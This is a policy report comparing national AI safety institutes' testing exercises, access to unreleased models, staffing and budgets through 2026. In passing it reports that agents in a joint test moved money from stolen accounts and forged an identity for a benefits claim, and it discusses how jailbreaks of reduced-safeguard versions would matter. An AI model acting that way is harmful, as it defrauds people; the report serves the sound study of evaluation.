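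The judges were usually more lenient than people. In one task, the agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. They also disagreed with people more often than the judge in the multilingual exercise had. Part of the increase in disagreement may come from a better method, because Singapore now kept the judges' verdicts off the sheet where people recorded their own.

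Other members added their own experiments. Korea ran the closed model at 11 settings of "temperature", which controls how random the output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models usually passed more often than smaller ones. France tested a simpler set of instructions for the judge, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. The simulated tools were a weakness throughout. For example, one agent created a fake identity for a social security application and then wrote that this was an exercise.

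#### The cyber tests

The British part of the exercise examined how much the design of a cyber test affects its result. The UK institute, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). They gave two openly available models 119 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver looks for a weakness in a computer system to find hidden text. Of these, 40 came from Cybench, a difficult professional-level set, and 79 from Intercode, an easier one.

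The testers had every model attempt each of the 119 puzzles ten times, and in the standard setup an attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. One model could therefore use nearly 3 billion tokens on a single version of the test. The testers then reran the test with one setting changed at a time, so the total grew quickly. This probably helps explain why only three members ran the tests, while Kenya, Canada and Korea helped analyse the results.

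The choice of puzzles affected the results most. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference. On the harder puzzles, one model reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, but doubling the limit hardly helped because the model used the extra tokens unproductively.

On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some attempts and failed them in others, so a single attempt per puzzle would give an unreliable score. But the uncertainty stopped falling after about five attempts, which means a small institute with few computers could run half as many attempts as the test did and lose little precision.

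### From tests to guidance in 2026

The network does not appear to have published a fourth joint exercise. Korea and Singapore's 2026 study of data leaks involved only those two members. The network has mainly published guidance in 2026.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises the points of agreement that the members published in February. Several address problems that came up in the exercises. The members agreed that testers should say what a test is for, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, report how uncertain the result is, read through transcripts even when money is short, and consider different languages and cultures. They left open which tests evaluators with limited money and staff should prioritise, and which methods to keep secret.

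After the Seoul meeting in July, the AI Security Institute announced the first detailed guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the network (NAAIMES). It is hard to tell how much of this guidance comes from the joint tests. NIST wrote that the February list reflected many of the US Center's own efforts, including a draft guide the Center had recently published for comment.

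### What taking part proves

The five institutes played quite different roles in the two larger exercises:

| Institute | Ten languages | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | ran the tests in all ten languages | ran the main tests on leaks and fraud |
| Japan | translated prompts, ran the Japanese tests, marked answers | marked Japanese answers, checked the English marks |
| South Korea | marked Korean answers | ran tests on settings and model size, marked answers, analysed cyber results |
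| Canada | contributed in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu | marked answers, analysed cyber results |
| France | marked French answers | supplied tasks, ran a test on another model |

An institute can mark answers without owning any tools or computers. In the multilingual exercise, a full set of prompts for two models produced 1,398 answers. If each takes two minutes, which is only a guess, one person could read them all in about 47 hours. Translating the prompts takes longer, but a member could still take part with one or two people who know the language well, and they do not have to work for a safety institute. Australia used researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency CSIRO, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

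Being named a leader of a joint test is also weak evidence of what an institute can do. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Japan as one of three leaders of the agent exercise, although Singapore and the UK led its two parts. Japan did more in the multilingual exercise, where its staff clearly ran a model and scored the results. Yet Japan's Cabinet Office concluded in April 2026 that the institute could not carry out evaluations. That seems too harsh for tests of public models with existing benchmarks, but fair for the independent examination of frontier models that the Cabinet Office wanted.

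On the five-step scale, the exercises show that Singapore, Japan, Korea and France can run tests on public models. They do not show this for Canada, which did translation, marking and analysis. They provide little evidence on whether any of the five countries could design a difficult test from scratch and run it without help.

### Could pooling replace national testing?

The joint exercises offer some support for the idea that the network makes a national testing team unnecessary, though no member government seems to have argued this openly. The same models are sold in most countries, so it is wasteful for ten teams to repeat the same cyber test. Britain and Singapore give away their testing software. A small institute could leave the expensive runs to others and contribute expertise that only it has, such as knowledge of how Korean speakers politely decline a request.

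The argument for joint testing is strong for languages. The network's members translated more than 6,000 prompts for the multilingual exercise, and few institutes employ people who can judge answers in both Kiswahili and Cantonese. A Canadian office with no visible testing team could still tell the others that a model was answering Cantonese questions in Mandarin.

Pooling works less well as a check on results. The pilot teams found Singapore's scoring problem because three of them had run the same test independently. If one laboratory had done the testing for every member, there would have been no second score to compare. At least a few institutes have to repeat each other's work, and even those that don't run tests need staff who can tell whether a foreign result applies at home.

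The joint tests also depend heavily on a few members. Singapore ran most of the language tests, and three members ran all the cyber tests. If Singapore lost its funding when its grant ends in 2027, members that had only translated and marked would struggle to continue without it.

The joint tests are also slow. The agent exercise ran from April to July 2025, according to Korea AISI's summary. Three months is reasonable for improving methods, but too long for a minister who wants to know whether a newly released model is dangerous.

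The exercises also did not cover the questions that matter most to security services. None appears to have involved an unreleased model, and none tested whether a model helps people make biological or chemical weapons. The cyber tests measured hacking skills, but only on public puzzles and openly available models.

Governments may be unwilling to share the more sensitive tests. The US Center worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale had tried it on roughly 30 frontier models and was withholding the questions so that developers could not train on them. A benchmark like this loses its value if it leaks, and each additional government that receives it makes a leak more likely.

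Japan's experience also suggests that joint work is not enough to build an institute's own ability to evaluate AI. The Japan AI Safety Institute has helped with both of the larger exercises, but in its March 2026 annual report it still listed developing that ability as a future task.

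## Access to models before their release

An institute with skilled staff and enough computers still cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer lets it. Before release, a closed model runs only on machines that the developer controls, and neither the UK institute nor the six that followed it can legally demand access. They depend on voluntary agreements with developers. A developer's home government can also object, as the United States did several times in 2026.

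### What an agreement can include

The US Center has given one of the fuller public accounts of such agreements. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they cover testing before and after release, research and information sharing. Developers often supply model versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and testing can take place in classified settings.

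Early access gives the developer time to fix what the testers find, though how much time depends on the agreement. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to submit advanced models for voluntary review 30 days before release, the Californian broadcaster KEYT reported. The international network's exercise on AI agents took three months, so an institute that receives a model a month before launch needs to have its tests ready.

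Versions with weaker safeguards let testers find out which questions a model can answer, including those it would normally refuse. Suppose the version meant for the public refuses 190 of 200 questions about nerve agents. This suggests that the safeguards mostly hold, but it reveals little about the danger if someone gets past them. If the version with weaker safeguards answers 150 of the same questions correctly, a successful jailbreak would give an attacker real expertise. If it answers only 20 correctly, the model has little dangerous knowledge for the safeguards to protect.

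Testers may also need technical help from the developer, which NIST's announcement does not mention. An unfamiliar model may need particular settings or connections to tools, and mistakes are easy to make. In the network's pilot exercise, differences in answer length and scoring moved Singapore's maths result by six points, even though all three teams could download and study the model. An engineer from the developer could prevent such errors, but the company would then have some influence over how the test is run.

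Secure facilities matter most for weapons-related tests, because the test questions may be secret. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the questions have to pass through them. Testing in a classified setting keeps the questions inside government, but the developer then has to trust the government with a valuable model. The testers also need security clearance, which would be an obstacle for institutes that rely on university researchers.

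Testers still need computing power. In April 2026 the UK institute found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Narrowing that range takes many more long runs, and there may not be time for them before a launch.

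### The US Center: few staff, five developers

Japan's Cabinet Office reports that in 2024 the US Center had about 30 staff and a target of 80. The Korean newspaper Edaily reported 34 staff in September 2026, so the Center seems hardly to have grown. According to its careers page, last updated on 30 September (NIST, 2026), neither its team for assessing frontier models nor its partnerships team was hiring.

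The Center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The UK institute receives £66 million a year (about $88 million), nearly nine times as much.

Yet the Center reported in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The UK institute had evaluated over 30 models by December 2025. The totals do not show which body did more, because one model can go through several evaluations and the American figure includes tests after release. But they show that a team of about 30 can test frontier models regularly if it has access to them.

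The Center has that access through agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms, and three new agreements added the other leading American companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The agreements are voluntary, but all five companies are American and have an obvious interest in good relations with the Commerce Department, which runs the Center and also controls exports. The Center can also call on evaluators from other agencies, so more people are available for a test than it employs.

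Access has not brought the Center much influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found and none that the Center had found. The Center may have reported its findings privately. In June, the administration stopped the Center from publishing its assessments, and the Center had only a minor role in that month's decisions to restrict new models.

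By November the Center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Critics feared that this would let politics affect its findings, while others thought it might bring more money. A bill in the House of Representatives would establish the Center in law and give it $20 million a year, although the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the work needs closer to $100 million.

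### Washington's restrictions in 2026

The UK institute began the year with better access than any other body outside the United States. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the institute was the only non-US government organisation to receive it for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later, according to The Star. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

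Four days before that debate, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic said it could not reliably comply with a restriction based on nationality and shut off both models for everyone, as AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the order had also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries.

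OpenAI's GPT-5.6 met a similar obstacle in the same month. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release, and the company at first restricted it to the United States. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

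In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government to approve which partners could use their most sensitive models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary, according to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Foreign institutes therefore could not read the rules that might determine what they could test.

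These restrictions were already a concern when the international network met in Seoul in July. According to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026), delegates asked to get relevant information from the US government earlier, before it took similar steps again. Kim Myung-joo, who heads Korea's institute, told Yoo that tighter American and Chinese controls could put countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage.

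In September the UK institute lost access to a major Anthropic model for the first time. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

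Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until American testers had examined them. A senior official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The British test of Astra is compatible with this policy if the Americans tested the model first. The policy would then only delay the UK institute's testing, whereas a release limited to American organisations excludes the institute entirely.

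On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name all the others, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

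| Model | Launch in 2026 | UK institute's early access | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | yes | published test results |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June | yes | minister's statement in the Lords |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | no | director's letter |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | yes | director's letter |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | reportedly withheld | press reports, which neither company confirmed |
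| Gemini 4 Argon | autumn | tests under way by 12 October | minister's statement |

### What the six institutes have

If the UK institute was the only foreign government body with access to Mythos in April, none of the other six institutes had access to it then. None of them had access to Mythos 5.1 at its launch either. The evidence for other models is thinner and consists mostly of agreements whose full terms are not public.

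| Country | Agreement with a developer | Exchange of information | Early testing of an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | institute with Anthropic, October 2025 | part of the agreement | planned, none reported |
| South Korea | unclear | evaluated models in the national project | unclear whether these were unreleased |
| Singapore | IMDA with Microsoft, June 2026; digital ministry with Anthropic, October 2026 | unclear | unclear |
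| Canada | institute with Cohere, 2025 | talks with OpenAI about its safety protocols | no results published |
| France | declaration signed by ten companies, November 2026 | developers promise to disclose known risks | no results published |
| India | institute not yet formally set up in October 2026 | companies report incidents to the government | no working institute to do it |

Japan's agreement is the clearest example of how signing an agreement does not guarantee testing, because it does not oblige Anthropic to supply a model early. Anthropic may well do so, but with Mythos 5.1 it left out even an institute that had tested its models for years.

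In Singapore, the regulator and the ministry signed the agreements, so the institute's researchers depend on other officials to pass on any access. Canada's talks with OpenAI concerned the company's rules for alerting the police, not access to unreleased models. The Paris declaration, in which companies promised to admit independent experts, comes closest to a general commitment, but it does not guarantee that the experts will come from a particular institute or receive a model before launch.

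Korea may have come closest to testing models before release, because some of the models its institute evaluated for the national project may not have been public at the time. The teams competing in that project rely on the government for computing power, so the government has much more influence over them than over OpenAI.

### If access can be withdrawn

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a London policy organisation, saw the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 as the start of a trend. He called any British AI strategy that relies on the UK institute beyond the next two years "unserious", TNW reported. In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a network of foreign institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

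Britain regained its access in October, which counts against the most pessimistic version of this argument, but it did so through diplomacy. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping the talks, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He also said that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". A smaller institute would have less to bargain with, since it has no record of finding flaws that developers want to fix.

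The effect of lacking early access depends on how the company releases the model. If anyone can buy access on launch day, the institute starts testing a few weeks late and cannot get problems fixed before release. If only approved American partners can use the model, the institute cannot test it at all, however many engineers it employs. Companies have restricted models in this way because of the models' cyber capabilities, which are among the things security services most want to test.

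A small institute could instead rely on the findings of a larger one. Canada, for example, agreed with Britain in October to share information about the risks of frontier models. Relying on Britain would take much less work than negotiating with every developer, but Canada would also lose information whenever Britain lost access to a model. The US Center is a poor substitute for Britain as long as it does not publish its assessments.

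Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. France already has something similar, because the EU's AI Act backs requests for access with fines. But such a law only binds companies that want to sell in the market it covers. If the US government forbade a developer to share a model with foreigners, the developer would have to break American law, pay the European fine or withdraw the model from Europe. Japan, Korea, Singapore and Canada each have a smaller market than the EU, so they would find it harder to make a company follow their law over America's.

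Domestic models are a more dependable place to start. Cohere in Canada, Mistral in France, Sarvam AI in India and the teams in Korea's national project do not need US government approval to let their own governments test a model. Their models may not pose the most serious risks, but by testing them evaluators could learn to keep a model confidential, meet a launch deadline and report weaknesses in time for the developer to fix them.

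## Staff, money and testing ability side by side

The six institutes publish very different amounts about themselves, so any comparison has gaps. In the table, O marks a figure from the institute or its government, R marks one from the press, a politician or another government, and P marks a plan. Staff figures start at each institute's founding date, and the last column is a judgement based on published evidence.

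| Institute and host | Founded | Staff at about 12 months | Staff at about 24 months | Latest staff figure | Money per year | Step on the testing scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: science department | Nov 2023 (O) | about 130, 60 of them researchers (R) | over 200 (R) | over 100 technical staff (O) | £60m (O) | 5, Feb 2024 |
| Japan: IPA | Feb 2024 (O) | not public | about 30, 20 of them full-time (O) | 31 (O); 60 by March 2027 (P) | £1.9m in fiscal 2024; £44m once (O) | 3, Feb 2025 |
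| Singapore: university centre, with IMDA | May 2024 (O) | not public | not public | 6 AI safety researchers at the centre (O) | £5.8m for the whole centre (O) | 4, Jan 2026 |
| Canada: industry department | Nov 2024 (O) | not public | not public | not public | £5.4m, including grants (O) | 1, by July 2026 |
| South Korea: ETRI | Nov 2024 (O) | 21 by mid-2025 (R); 30 by the end of 2025 (P) | total not public | 6 testers (R) | £5.0m (R) | 3, July 2025 |
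| France: four member bodies | Jan 2025 (O) | none of its own | not due until Jan 2027 | none of its own | no budget of its own | 3, July 2025, through members |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | announced Jan 2025 (O) | none public | not due until Jan 2027 | none public | £0.4m for the Mission's safety work (O) | none |

Published comparisons supply little of the missing information. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues listed Japan's budget as "unclear", and Japan's Cabinet Office compared Japan's institute only with the British and American ones. International directories can also be misleading. The OECD's *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026), an entry added in July, lists "conducting model evaluation studies" among the institute's activities, although the Cabinet Office had found three months earlier that the institute could not evaluate models itself.

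### Counting staff the same way

The British figure at 12 months comes from ZDNet Korea's *英 정부, AI 보안연구소에 '1천200억원' 쏟았다…한국은?* (2025), which reported 130 staff at the end of 2024, 60 of them researchers. This is plausible because Hogarth had aimed for 50 to 60 technical researchers by then.

According to the same article, the Korean institute grew from seven people at its opening to 21 in the first half of 2025, though Asia Economy had counted eight at the opening. At that pace, the institute would have reached its target of 30 by the end of the year, but neither it nor the science ministry appears to have published a later total.

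Japan's headcount is easier to interpret. Kenji Hiramoto, the deputy director of the Japan AI Safety Institute, said in February 2026 that it had about 20 full-time staff and about ten who also held other posts. If those ten work there one day a week, the institute has about 22 full-time equivalents; if they work half-time, it has about 25. That is roughly a ninth to an eighth of the British institute's reported 200 staff, some of whom may also be part-time.

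### Converting the money

Each currency has one exchange rate throughout this section. One pound is $1.34 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), S$1.71 (The Straits Times), ¥200 (the Cabinet Office) and approximately C$1.85. The Korea Times converted ₩29.7 trillion to $22.5 billion, which makes ₩1,320 to the dollar and about ₩1,770 to the pound. The Indian sum uses the earlier conversion of ₹204.6 million to $2.4 million.

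The British science department, DSIT, planned £66 million for the UK institute in the financial year 2025 to 2026 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). Those four years make up the £240 million in the Spending Review, so the £66 million is additional. The money was meant to keep the institute's existing work going.

HM Treasury has since promised another £120 million. If the institute receives it over the three years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

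| Institute | Calculation | Pounds per year | Who can use the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £240m ÷ 4 | £60m | the institute |
| Japan, fiscal 2024 | ¥380m ÷ 200 | £1.9m | the institute |
| Japan, supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 | ¥8.8bn ÷ 200 | £44m, once | the institute, its contractors and a partner laboratory |
| Singapore | S$50m ÷ 5 ÷ 1.71 | £5.8m | the whole Digital Trust Centre |
| Canada, 2024 commitment | C$50m ÷ 5 ÷ 1.85 | £5.4m | the office, CIFAR and the National Research Council |
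| South Korea, 2026 | ₩8.9bn ÷ 1,770 | £5.0m | the institute |
| India | $2.4m ÷ 5 ÷ 1.34 | £0.4m | the Mission's safety programme |

Singapore, Canada and South Korea seem to spend almost the same amount, about 8% to 10% of the British budget, but only the Korean figure is the institute's own budget. A 10% shift in one exchange rate could change their order.

Without CIFAR's share, Canada has £2.5 million a year for the office and the government laboratory together. If a fifth of the Singapore centre's grant goes to AI safety, that is £1.2 million a year. This figure excludes what IMDA spends on its own staff and toolkits, so it probably understates Singapore's testing effort.

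South Korea budgeted ₩7.2 billion to run its institute in 2025 and another ₩11.6 billion to develop AI safety technology, ZDNet Korea reported. Together they come to £10.6 million, but the article did not say how much of the research money the institute would spend itself. The running budget grew by about 23% between 2025 and 2026, if the ₩8.9 billion for 2026 covers the same costs.

If Canada's second C$50 million also covers five years, the yearly total will double to £10.8 million while the two commitments overlap. The C$2 million for cyber defence research is too small to change that total much.

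France has no comparable budget figure. Inria's €13.5 million evaluation programme is not INESIA's budget, just as the cost of Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer is not part of the UK institute's £60 million.

### Japan's money against Britain's

At the Cabinet Office's rate, the UK's initial £100 million is ¥20 billion. The two Japanese sums compare with it as follows:

- ¥380 million ÷ ¥20 billion = 1.9%
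- ¥8.8 billion ÷ ¥20 billion = 44%

A single supplementary budget therefore raised Japan's funding from about 2% of Britain's £100 million starting budget to nearly half. But the £100 million was not an annual budget, so neither percentage compares a year of testing in Japan with a year of testing in Britain.

The British institute's current budget is £60 million (¥12 billion) a year. Japan's ¥380 million is about 3% of that and its ¥8.8 billion is 73%, but the 73% is correct only if Japan spends the whole ¥8.8 billion in one year. It may spend much of the money that quickly, because METI's part of the work is due to finish by March 2027. If the money has to last for the three years of the Cabinet Office's roadmap, it comes to ¥2.9 billion (£14.7 million) a year, about a quarter of the British budget.

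Spending £44 million in one year would be unusual for an institute with a planned staff of 60. It would come to about £730,000 a head, compared with about £330,000 at the UK institute in 2025, if it had 200 staff. The Japanese institute could spend £730,000 a head only by paying other organisations for most of the work, as METI's plan provides.

### Pace in months

In the table below, a large rise in money means that the yearly budget grew by at least half. The British count starts with the taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023.

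| Institute | Announcement to opening | Opening to 30 staff | Opening to first published test | Opening to first large rise in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 7 | 6 at most | 6 | about 36, if spent within four years |
| Japan | 1.5 | 22 at most, including concurrent posts | 12, joint | 22 |
| Singapore | 0 | not public | 6, joint | none in 30 |
| Canada | 7 | not public | none | 19, if spent within ten years |
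| South Korea | 6 | 13 planned, not confirmed | 8, joint | none in 24 |
| France | 0 | no staff of its own | 6, joint, through its members | none of its own in 22 |
| India | more than 20, still not open | none public | none | none |

Hiramoto said that Japan's institute opened about a month and a half after the prime minister announced it, much faster than in Britain, Korea or Canada. The Centre for Future Generations was wrong about the opening, but right about what followed, when it described Japan in 2024 as building its institute more slowly than Britain. Britain had more than 30 technical researchers within six months, while Japan had only 20 full-time staff of any kind after two years.

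The same think tank pointed out that an institute built from an existing body need not start slowly, and gave Singapore as its example. Singapore's first published test came after six months, because the institute took part in the network's pilot of November 2024. France's INESIA opened just as quickly, but then worked for about a year before releasing a programme.

None of the six institutes appears to have published a frontier-model test that it designed and ran alone, so the test dates refer to joint work. Singapore took 20 months to publish results from software its own staff had written.

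India's pace looks even slower if the count starts with the public consultations on an institute, which the government had announced by 25 October 2024 (Iyer, 2024, *From Safety to Innovation*). Two years later, the government still had not formally set up the institute.

### How the order changes

Ranking the six by different measures produces quite different lists:

| Measure | Order, highest or fastest first |
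|---|---|
| Announcement to opening | Singapore and France, Japan, South Korea, Canada, India |
| Money in 2026, including grants and the host's other work | Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, India, France |
| Money without those additions, mid-2025 | South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore; none for France and India |
| The same, after Japan's supplementary budget | Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore; none for France and India |
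| Joint exercises in which the institute ran models | Singapore (3), then Japan, South Korea and France (1 each), Canada (0); India not a member |
| Step on the testing scale | Singapore, South Korea, Japan and France, Canada, India |

Singapore's institute has the smallest budget of the four that have one, if the estimate of a fifth is right, and the strongest record of published testing. Japan's had the third-largest budget until December 2025, when its budget became the largest, but what it could test did not immediately change. France's tied for fastest to open and has no budget of its own.

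The counts of joint exercises come from *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which records what each member of the international network did in its three rounds of joint tests. According to the paper, Japan ran models in the second round but not in the third, while Korea and France did the reverse.

The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work. A missing entry means only that a report mentions no such work.

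The study also shows that the number of people involved is a poor guide to testing ability. By its estimate, Canada had nine credited authors on the agent exercise, more than Korea (seven), France (six) or Japan (three). Yet Canada is the only one of the five for which Adan and colleagues found no model run in any exercise.

### Testers, coordinators and a change of course

The institutes in Singapore and Korea now test AI systems. The evidence is stronger for Singapore, which has published its methods, its results and the number of test runs behind them. It is less clear how IMDA and the university centre divide the work, but both are part of the institute.

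Korea's place in this comparison is fairly secure, because its joint work with Singapore is public and lawmakers have official data on the six people who run tests. The scores from its other testing are private, so the quality of that testing is unknown. Losing one tester would cut the team by a sixth.

Japan changed its policy in 2026. The budget, the secondments and the revised AI plan are all official, but their result is still uncertain. Japan's institute would belong among those that test models if it published an evaluation that its own engineers had run on a current frontier model.

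Canada's institute remains a coordinating office. Japan's Cabinet Office grouped it with those of Singapore and Korea, but those two run their own tests. The evidence for calling Canada's a coordinating office is strong for its first two years and weaker for 2027, because part of the new C$50 million is for model evaluations. Adan and colleagues could not tell from the records whether Canada had chosen its supporting role or lacked the means for a larger one.

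France is also a coordinator. This classification is among the most certain, because INESIA's design leaves testing to its members. France supplied its own cybersecurity benchmark for the joint exercise published in February 2025, days after the minister announced INESIA, so work on the benchmark must have begun before the institute existed.

India was in neither group as of October 2026, though this could have changed since. Other countries tested AI agents in Hindi and Telugu in the network's exercise, which had no Indian member. Those were two of the three languages in which the automated judges disagreed most often with people.

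## How far funding explains the differences

Governments took up the idea of an AI safety institute so quickly after the Bletchley summit that people began to talk of a "Bletchley effect" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A government can announce an institute's name and mission quickly, but none of the six began with a budget close to Britain's. This suggests a simple explanation for the differences between the institutes, which is that a government that copies the UK institute's name and mission without similar funding gets a small office that writes guidance.

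The funding explanation assumes that a small budget pays for few staff and that a small staff can do little more than write guidance. The first assumption is mostly arithmetic. If the UK institute has 200 staff, it spends about £300,000 a year on each of them. At that rate, £5 million would pay for about 17 people. South Korea's institute has about that much money and reportedly had 21 staff in mid-2025. The second assumption is less certain, because the Korean and Singaporean institutes both run tests with small teams.

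| Case | Little money? | Mainly guidance or coordination? | Fit with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan until December 2025 | yes | yes | good |
| Japan since then | no, for one budget | yes, on the latest evidence | too early to judge |
| Canada | yes | yes | the result fits, the cause is doubtful |
| South Korea | yes | no, it runs tests | poor |
| Singapore | yes | no, it runs tests | poor |
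| France | no budget of its own | yes, its members do the testing | partial |
| India | almost none | no working office yet | worse than the explanation predicts |

### Japan before and after the money

Japan provides the best evidence that funding explains the differences. For two years its institute had a small fraction of the British institute's budget and mainly wrote guides, which the Cabinet Office concluded was because it lacked staff and money. In December 2025 the government gave the institute about 23 times as much as the year before, which makes Japan the closest of the six to an experiment on the effect of funding.

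If money was the main constraint, new funding should have led to more staff and more tests. The British government announced its first £100 million in April 2023, and ten months later government staff were testing unreleased models. In October 2026, ten months after Japan's new budget, the latest published headcount for its institute was still April's figure of 31, and the institute does not appear to have published an evaluation of a frontier model.

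That month the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that 30 researchers, engineers and others from the two countries met for two days, and that the Korean side presented its work on model evaluation and on red-teaming multimodal systems. Korea's yearly budget is about a ninth of Japan's one-off sum, but the Korean institute already had testing methods to share.

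The comparison with Britain is somewhat unfair to Japan. Much of the Japanese money pays for contracts that run until March 2027, and officials planned to build a test environment before running evaluations in it. Any officials on loan from ministries had been at the institute for six months at most. The British taskforce, by contrast, spent its first months recruiting researchers.

The experiment has another problem, which waiting longer will not solve. The money came in the same month as the prime minister's target of 200 staff and the cabinet's promise to double the institute's size. If in 2027 the institute has 60 people and publishes its own tests, it will be impossible to tell whether the money or the political pressure made the difference. But if it spends the ¥8.8 billion, stays at 30 or 40 people and releases tools that contractors built, money was probably not the main obstacle,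 and the limits on pay that the institute itself complained about would be a more likely cause.

### Where money explains less

Canada's office has mainly published guidance, as the funding explanation predicts, but this was because the government chose to give more than half of its first C$50 million to CIFAR's research programme. That share, C$5.4 million a year, would pay for about 36 people at C$150,000 each, or about ten at the British cost per employee, which is still more than Korea's six testers.

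Nicolas Papernot, who co-directs the grant programme, wanted more researchers to understand how general-purpose AI works so that regulators could call on their expertise (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). He also thought that cryptographic methods could make developers, rather than regulators and the public, bear the cost of testing a system for a particular property. If that research succeeds, governments may need fewer testers. But the first grants were small, typically C$100,000 for up to a year, with up to C$700,000 over two or three years for larger networks.

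Singapore's institute joined the international network's first test within six months of its founding, on a grant that also covered privacy, digital identity and other work. A small budget was enough because the government had already paid for much of what the institute needed. Earlier spending can therefore replace a new budget. The regulator, IMDA, had been developing testing toolkits since 2022, though it does not appear to have published what they cost. Japan also had strong laboratories, but its institute could only use their results. IMDA helped build Singapore's toolkits and also represents the institute abroad, so it could use them immediately.

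For comparison, the US Center completed more than 40 evaluations on $10 million a year. Japan's Cabinet Office and the Korean press put its staff at 30 to 34, while the Japan AI Safety Institute's 2026 annual report gave about 60. With 60 staff, the budget would be only about $167,000 per person for salaries and everything else, so if that figure is right, other agencies probably pay some of them.

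A small team can test frontier models regularly if developers provide them, as American companies do for their own government. None of the six governments is the home government of OpenAI or Anthropic, and a larger budget would not give them that advantage.

### Other explanations

Canada and South Korea make the most useful comparison. Their institutes opened in the same month with almost the same annual funding, but Korea's runs models and Canada's does not appear to. Korea's opened inside a laboratory that could lend it researchers from the first day, while Canada's opened inside a ministry. The host body therefore seems to explain a difference that funding does not, although Canada also gave away much of its budget in grants. With only one such pair, it is unclear whether the host or the grants mattered more.

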